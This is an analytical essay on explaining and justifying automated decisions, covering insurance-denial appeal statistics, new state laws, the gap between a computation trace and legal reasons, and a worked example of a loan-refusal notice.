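The figures do not show how many denials involved an algorithm, so most of what is known about the role of algorithms comes from lawsuits. Patients suing Cigna in California allege that its doctors signed denials in batches after software had selected them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, families allege that the insurer relied on a program that predicts how long elderly patients need care, and stopped paying when the predicted time was up. UnitedHealth denies that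 the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue their claim that the insurer broke its contract, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions.

Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI tool must also consider the patient's medical history and cannot rely only on data about groups. This second requirement would help a patient who recovers more slowly than average. The law would not affect most of the denials in the HealthCare.gov data, because medical necessity is rarely the stated reason for them. However, those data exclude refusals made before treatment, in which medical judgement probably plays a larger part.

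### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those who do may differ from those who do not, so these figures do not show that 30% of platforms' restrictions or 37% of insurers' denials are wrong.

The HealthCare.gov appeals reveal little about how many denials were wrong. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.8%. The lower figure counts only the 97,119 denials that insurers reversed on appeal, and the higher figure also counts every denial that nobody appealed.

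To narrow this down, one has to know who appeals. Let e be the share of all denials that are wrong and R the share of appeals that succeed. Let a₁ be the chance that a person with a wrong denial appeals, and a₀ the chance that a person with a correct one does. Then

e / (1 − e) = R / (1 − R) × a₀ / a₁

If 37% of appealed denials were wrong, the error rate among all denials is also 37%, provided that people with wrong denials and people with correct ones are equally likely to appeal. If people with wrong denials are ten times as likely to appeal, the error rate is 5.5%. If they are half as likely, it is 54%.

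Appeal figures can make an insurer's decisions look worse or better than they are. A patient who can see that her insurer has confused two treatments has a good reason to appeal, so appealed decisions are likely to contain more errors than average. But a patient who gets a vague letter may assume that the insurer is right, so worse notices keep more wrong decisions out of the appeal figures.

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that the program has an error rate of over 90%, because patients won more than 90% of the appeals. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Their figure is a good reason to investigate the program, but with so few appeals it does not show that nine in ten of the program's predictions are wrong.

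Officials rarely review decisions that nobody appealed, but Michigan reviewed its unemployment agency's unappealed fraud findings. Staff reversed about 70% of them, a smaller share than judges had overturned on appeal. The reversal rate on appeal had somewhat overstated the error rate, but it was correct evidence of a serious problem.

A reversed denial does not always prove an error. An insurer may pay because the patient sent a new medical report, or because the claim is too small to argue about. KFF initially reported that insurers upheld 56% of appealed denials in 2023, compared with 66% in its figures for 2024, although they denied about the same share of claims in both years. Part of the difference may come from the data, since *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025) has since been updated with corrected figures.

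To find the real error rate, a regulator could ask independent experts to review a random sample of all denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. About 400 files would be enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within five percentage points. The lender in the loan example could do the same with its refusals, and it would probably find other applicants whose files contain the debts of someone with the same name.

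### California and Colorado

Two American states will require explanations for many more kinds of automated decision. Both states' requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay it. These decisions include those about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, the deployer must explain in plain language, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, what it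 decided and what part the tool played. The consumer can have wrong data corrected and ask for meaningful human review.

The Colorado law would give the loan applicant a right to have the lender correct its own data and a right to have a person reconsider the refusal, neither of which Regulation B provides. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so she could not sue under it. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

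The rules that fill in the law's details are still in draft. They have yet to settle how much influence a tool must have before the law applies, which matters to a lender whose officers sign every refusal. The attorney general's office has kept the January start date but plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. If the office keeps its promise, a lender that sends careless explanations will face little risk of enforcement at first.

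California's rules come from its consumer privacy law and cover fewer systems. They apply only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover a lender whose credit officer takes an active part in decisions. Consumers can ask how the technology used their information and what the outcome was. This may not matter much for loans, because the privacy law exempts a lot of the data that lenders handle under federal financial rules. Californians will notice the change more when an employer's software rejects their job application.

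### Notices that give people something to check

The table compares phrases from the notices and statements above by what a recipient could do with them.

| Phrase | Who uses it | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" | American lenders | Her credit report, from the agency named in the same letter |
| "Length of residence" | American lenders | The date in her file, but not how long would have been enough |
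| "Promotional overlay on image" | Google Shopping | The product picture |
| "This account was determined to violate terms of use" | Facebook and Instagram | Nothing, because it identifies neither the rule nor the post |

All four phrases are standard, so standard wording does not make a notice useless. A company can send everyone the same words if they direct each person to a particular record, picture or sentence that she can compare with what she knows. The phrase about delinquent obligations is especially useful because the letter also states who holds the record and how to dispute it.

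But even a well-worded reason does not get people to object if objecting is hard. Platform users have filed 165 million appeals even though most of the statements in the database are poor, probably because complaining is free and takes a few taps on the screen where the notice appeared. A patient has to write to her insurer and may need records from her doctor. The difference in how often people object therefore reflects the effort of objecting more than the quality of the reasons.

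The number of appeals is a poor measure of how well a notice explains a decision. A user who can see which sentence broke which rule may accept that the platform was right, so clearer notices could lead to fewer appeals. A higher share of those appeals should succeed, since people with weak cases would drop out and people with strong ones would know what to argue. A large platform could test this by sending the exact rule and the offending passage to a random half of its users and the usual notice to the other half. It would also need to review a sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, to check that the clearer notices had not simply discouraged people from appealing.

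## From a trace of the computation to reasons that can be reviewed

An American lender may give "length of residence" as a reason for refusing an applicant without explaining why it should count against them. The phrase names a cause of the refusal but does not show that the refusal was justified. Even a perfect record of the computation would not show that.

### What a complete trace leaves out

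A cause is whatever produced the decision, while a *legal reason* is a ground that justifies it, given the facts and the rule that applies to them. A bribe may cause an official to grant a permit, but it is not a legal reason to grant one. Writers on AI often merge the two. For example, Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, says that explanations of single outputs "justify individual algorithmic decisions", for instance by taking account of the features that influenced them.

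The whole trace of the loan decision fits on one line:

300 + 4 × 30 − 3 × 40 − 40 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 280, and 280 < 300, so refuse

The formula involved no other steps, so the trace is complete and faithful. A legal reason for the same refusal would instead start from the lender's rules, which deduct 40 points for each missed payment and require a refusal when the score is below 300. The register entry proves that this applicant missed a payment, so she scored 280 and the lender refused her application.

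The formula multiplies 40 by a number in her file, but the rule is about payments she herself missed. If the number is wrong, the legal reason fails even though the trace is still correct.

The trace includes the cutoff of 300 but not the policy it was meant to implement. Suppose the lender's management had set the cutoff at 280 for small loans, and a programmer had typed 300 by mistake. The trace would be the same even though the policy entitled her to the loan, and only someone who had read the policy could notice the mistake.

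The lender's rule also has to comply with the law. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that Article 18(3) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use "relevant and accurate information" on a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Another person's missed payment is not accurate information about this applicant, and it is debatable whether ten months at an address is a financial or economic circumstance. The trace shows that the lender gave her 20 points for the ten months, but not whether the lender was allowed to count them.

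Finally, the computation ended before she objected, so the trace cannot contain an answer to her objection. Rerunning the formula on the same file would only produce 280 again.

A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. Suppose the lender's written policy bars loans to anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 35%, but the formula does not apply this limit, and an officer discovers the limit only after the applicant complains.

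| | Would warrant a refusal | Would not warrant a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the refusal | A payment that she really missed | The namesake's missed payment |
| Did not cause it | The 35% limit that the officer found later | Her fixed-term contract |

The refusal she received is justified only if she really missed a payment. The lender might use the 35% limit to refuse her again in a new decision, but courts that follow *Chenery* or *Ermakov* would not normally let the lender substitute that limit for the original ground. The lender therefore needs the trace to show what it acted on, and the rule and evidence to show that it was entitled to act.

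### Rules that nobody can defend

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that people calling for explanation usually treat as one. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous and complicated to follow, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow its rules but cannot see why they make sense. Selbst and Barocas find that laws such as the GDPR and the technical methods both deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

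Suppose a lender's model takes 15 points off the credit score of anyone who fills in the form entirely in capital letters, because such people repaid less often in the past. An applicant could easily understand this rule and still not know whether it was a fair reason to refuse her.

People usually judge a rule by intuition. They accept that missed payments should count because they can see the connection with repaying a loan. But lenders use machine learning partly because it finds connections that nobody would have guessed, so intuition helps least with the rules that most need checking. Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how developers built a model as well as of the model itself. In the capital letters example, the development records might show that the rule had nothing to do with how people write, because one branch, in a town where a factory had closed, had scanned its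 forms with software that capitalised everything.

A regulator or a court could use such records more easily than an applicant could. The records would not help with the namesake's payment, because in that case the system applied a sensible rule to a false fact.

### Explanations that hide the real basis

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to post-hoc explanations altogether. They argue that the usual methods, which they call "insincere-by-design", often cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision. An explanation from LIME, for example, describes a simpler model, not the one that made the decision. Where appropriate, they would use a model that people can read, while openly acknowledging that it may be less accurate.

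Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* replies that simplifying is not the same as making things up. A driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch, even though this leaves out nearly all the physics. Scientific laws also leave out details.

The reply is right about simplification in general, but some simplifications mislead. The driver's account is good because pressing the clutch would have kept the engine running. "If you hadn't missed the payment, you would have got the loan" also leaves out most of the formula, but rerunning the file without the missed payment would confirm it.

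A readable model does not guarantee justifiable decisions either. The loan formula is as readable as a model can be, yet it produced a refusal that the lender cannot justify. Babic and Cohen's remedy would stop a lender from giving sham reasons, but somebody would still have to check the lender's actual reasons.

### Justification instead of explanation

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2021 that people affected by AI decisions need a justification more than a technical explanation, because they want to know whether the decision fits the rules of their society. Górski applies this idea to credit, arguing that technical explanations alone are a "regulatory fiction" because a bank that provides them formally complies with the law while the customer learns nothing she can act on.

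He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what justifies it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the experiments that support it. Similarly, a judge's mood may influence a ruling, and nobody expects the judgment to describe that mood or which neurons fired. Explanation methods describe how the system arrived at its output, but a customer needs the facts of her case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, connected by an argument that she and a supervisory body can follow.

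European regulators go some way towards this in their guidelines on automated decisions, which Górski cites. They ask organisations to disclose the categories of data used and why they are pertinent, how the organisation built any profile, why it is relevant and how it affects the decision. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision. Courts have often accepted less. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered it enough to disclose the weights that a system gives to each factor across all cases. From these weights, the loan applicant would learn that a missed payment lowers her score by 40 points, but not that the lender had recorded one for her. Both rulings predate the EU Court of Justice's decision in Dun & Bradstreet and are hard to reconcile with it.

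Górski goes too far in considering formulas and weights useless to consumers. This applicant can see from the figures 40, 280 and 300 that she was refused the loan because of the missed payment. Górski's evidence comes largely from studies in which lawyers saw passages of text with the important fragments highlighted, which is very different from reading a four-line scorecard.

His description of a justification as "persuasive" also carries a risk, because a lender could write a persuasive letter about the 35% limit without ever having applied it. The Court of Justice asks for the principles "actually applied", so a justification that ignores the trace would not be enough.

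Other researchers have also found that explanation methods and legal requirements do not match. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports on a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so. An earlier paper by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), derived requirements from several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability. Each field needed different properties, and current methods fell short of all of them, particularly correctness and indicating how certain they are.

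Sovrano and colleagues rated SHAP best for the AI Act, but their ratings have a related limit. The researchers acknowledge that a legal explanation may have to go beyond causes, but they rated the methods on properties such as faithfulness and complexity, so a method could get the highest rating without mentioning a rule.

*An Uninterpretable Right*, which takes the most pessimistic view, argues that legal and machine reasoning are so different that a right to an explanation is reassuring but misleading. This is convincing if the model has to supply the legal reason by itself, but the lender can take its rule from its lending policy and its evidence from the register. The lender has no legal reason to give, however, when nobody can state the model's grounds as a rule, for instance when a language model reacts to the general tone of an application. The lender should not refuse a loan on such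 grounds.

### Whether people do any better

People also invent reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. If courts put up with this from officials, it may seem unfair to expect more from a machine.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues reply that AI systems should be held to the standard that people already meet. They argue that a lower standard would let organisations use their software to avoid accountability, while a higher one could hold back useful systems. They add that the law has never required people to provide the equivalent of a trace.

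But they found that people and machines have different strengths as explainers. A person can usually answer questions about a decision months later without having prepared, though the answer may be inaccurate or shaped by social pressure. A machine can store its inputs and steps exactly and repeat them on demand, but only if somebody designed it to do so. It also deals poorly with factors nobody planned for. The applicant's objection introduces such a factor. An officer can understand it at once, but the formula has no field for "belongs to someone else".

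As Schauer argued, a stated reason constrains even an insincere official in later cases. A letter written by a language model does not constrain a separate scoring formula, which will keep producing the same scores whatever the letter contains. The lender has to create that constraint itself, by changing the formula when it relies on a reason the lender cannot defend.

So the content of the reasons should meet the same standard whether a person or a machine made the decision. But it is reasonable to ask for better proof that a machine's reasons were the real ones, because that proof is easier to get. A lender can rerun last March's formula in a second, but it can't recreate an officer's state of mind from last March. If the lender kept no records, courts already have ways to respond, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, such as drawing inferences against the party that could have supplied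 the information.

### Systems that argue from rules

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built Algocate, a prototype that lets people contest algorithmic decisions, and tried it on a credit system. They distinguish explanations from justifications much as Yurrita and colleagues do. A justification needs a *norm* (a standard independent of the system) and evidence that the norm applies to the case. For the loan, one norm could be that only payments the applicant herself missed may count against her. Someone has to write that norm down, and Algocate could not determine on its own whose missed payment it was.

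*Computational argumentation* gives objections a formal place. A program stores arguments together with a list of which ones attack which others. The loan dispute might contain four:

- A: The lender should refuse, because she missed a payment and scored 280.
- B: The payment is not hers. (Attacks A)
- C: The name on the register entry matches hers. (Attacks B)
- D: The dates of birth differ. (Attacks C)

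In the most cautious version of the standard method, the program accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected. It repeats this until nothing changes. Here it accepts D and rejects C. B then has no attackers left, so the program accepts B and rejects A, and the refusal no longer stands.

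*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours argumentation because people can challenge the explanations it produces, and claims that they can't challenge explanations based on examples or rules. The second claim is overstated, since the applicant could dispute any rule-based explanation that mentioned the missed payment. But argumentation does specify the effect of her objection, because the program has to withdraw the refusal if the objection succeeds.

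But the program works only with the arguments it receives. If nobody compares the dates of birth, D is missing, so the program accepts C, rejects B and wrongly upholds the refusal, even though it makes no logical error.

### Models restricted to lawful grounds

Another approach is to build the model only from inputs that the law allows, so that every cause of a decision is at least a permissible ground for it. Under Article 18(3), a lender would keep data on income and debts but drop data from social networks, which some researchers have used to predict repayment. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can still bring race or gender into a score.

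Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that a model can reconstruct age or gender from shopping habits even after a lender deletes those fields. The lender cannot test for this unless it knows its customers' age and gender. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would therefore let companies collect such data but use it only for testing. A lender that followed this advice would have to keep the data away from its credit officers, who might otherwise use it in lending decisions.

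Restricting the inputs would make it easier to state a lawful rule for each deduction. But it would not have protected the applicant, because missed payments are a lawful ground for a deduction and the entry recording them was false.

### A person who answers for the reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that someone often has to be directly responsible for a decision made with AI, and that nobody can take this responsibility without an explanation of the system's recommendation. They prefer explanations that give reasons, and they test this on a case where the person and the system disagree. Suppose a credit officer thinks an applicant is a good customer, but the system recommends a refusal. If the officer sees only a score of 280, he can't tell which of them is right. If the system also reports one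 missed payment, he knows what to check.

Górski compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. A Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion. Even if it nearly always follows such opinions, it cannot give "the expert decided" as its whole justification. A bank that buys or calculates a score should likewise have to explain why it accepted the score in the particular case.

An officer adopts the reasons in this sense only if he can point to a document that supports each sentence of the letter and is free to decide otherwise. This takes more work than clicking a button. Green warned that an officer without that freedom would only be there to take the blame.

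Górski expects that language models could draft the justification from the file and the results of explanation methods. Because the models may invent facts, he proposes adding a layer of logical rules that express how the credit system works. Such drafts could save an officer time if the software linked every sentence to an entry in the decision record. If the officer signed a fluent draft without opening those entries, the justification would still be a regulatory fiction.

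### A complete notice for the loan refusal

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends short, plain-language letters giving the reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to have those decisions reviewed. Abiri is concerned with whether the public accepts a system's authority, but a reassuring letter could win that acceptance even if the reasons it gave were wrong. Every part of the notice below therefore gives the applicant something to check. All names and details in it are invented.

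> **Your loan application**
>
> We have refused your application. Please check the four figures below. If one is wrong, tell us, and another officer will decide again.
>
> - Income: 30,000 euros a year, from your application. This added 120 points.
> - Debt repayments: 40% of your income, which we worked out from your application. This took off 120 points.
> - Missed payments: one, an instalment of 85 euros to a furniture shop, due last May. The national credit register reported it to us on 3 March. This took off 40 points.
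> - Time at your address: ten months, from your application. This added 20 points.
>
> Every application starts with 300 points, and our lending policy requires at least 300 for approval. You have 280. Without the missed payment you would have 320, and we would have approved the loan.
>
> The register matched the missed payment to you by name. We have not checked that it is yours. The score is only an estimate, and some people with fewer than 300 points would repay their loans.
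>
> If the payment is not yours, call or write to us. You do not need to send proof, because we can compare the entry with your identity papers. You can also ask the register to correct it. If you think another figure is wrong, we will tell you what your score would be with the right one.
>
> You can object until 4 September. If you object by 11 March, we will answer by 16 March and keep your interest rate open until then.
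>
> I made this decision after I had seen the score. My colleague Ms Brandt will review any objection, and she can approve the loan without asking me. If you disagree with her, you can go to the financial ombudsman free of charge.
>
> M. Keller, credit officer, 4 March

Each part of the notice needs a matching entry in the decision record, or Ms Brandt and the ombudsman will have to take Mr Keller's word for it.

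| Part of the notice | Matching entry in the decision record |
|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | The four values as the formula received them, and the full register entry, including the date of birth |
| Rule and threshold | The March version of the formula, and the page of the lending policy that sets the cutoff |
| Decisive ground | Two runs of the formula: 280 with the missed payment and 320 without it |
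| Uncertainty | "Matched by name; identity not checked" |
| Corrections and queries | Empty on 4 March; later her objection, any recalculations and the answers |
| Deadline | The date of sending, proof of delivery, and the date on which the interest rate expires |
| Reviewer | When Mr Keller opened and confirmed the file; Ms Brandt's power to approve |

The applicant has never bought furniture on instalments, so she sees the mistake when she reaches the third figure. She doesn't have to do any arithmetic, because the letter tells her that she was refused the loan because of the missed payment. She calls the same afternoon. Ms Brandt opens the register entry, finds a different date of birth, removes the missed payment and gets 320.

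She can simply reply, "The missed payment belongs to another person. We have removed it, approved your loan and told the register about the mistake." This answers the objection, which rerunning the original file could not have done. If the dates of birth had matched, she would have had to say so, and the applicant could have taken the comparison to the ombudsman.

The trace alone would also have shown her that the lender had recorded a missed payment. The rest of the notice showed her where the entry came from, that nobody had checked it, and who could correct it before her interest rate expired.

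### Where the notice has to compromise

The sentence about scoring 320 is true but selective. Mr Keller could just as truthfully have written that ten more months at her address would have been enough. He had a good reason to choose the missed payment, which was the only figure that came from outside and the one most likely to be wrong. The full list above the sentence also means that nothing is hidden. If a lender used 300 inputs, people would not finish a letter that listed them all. The lender could print the entries it got from other organisations, along with any that would have changed the result on their own, and attach the rest. The letter would be easier to read but less complete, and some applicants would never open the attachment.

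The warning about uncertainty is vague because the lender does not lend to people who score below 300 and so never learns how many of them would have repaid. A precise statement such as "applicants like you have a 74% chance of repaying" would look more informative, but it would be dishonest because nobody at the lender could show that it was true.

Mr Keller sent the letter before anyone had compared the dates of birth. He admitted this in the letter, which kept it faithful and let him send it the same day, but the applicant still received a wrongful refusal. The lender should have waited, because the comparison takes only seconds. There would be a stronger case for sending the letter immediately if the register needed two weeks to answer a query, because an applicant who is about to lose a flat would rather have an honest, incomplete letter now.

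The conflict would be sharper with a language model, since the lender might have to run the file dozens of times to find out what had affected the decision. The lender could send the inputs, their sources and the lending rule at once, and the test results a week later, dated separately. If the tests confirmed the stated ground, they would clarify the original reasons. If they showed that something else had caused the refusal, the lender should withdraw it and decide again rather than quietly correct the letter.
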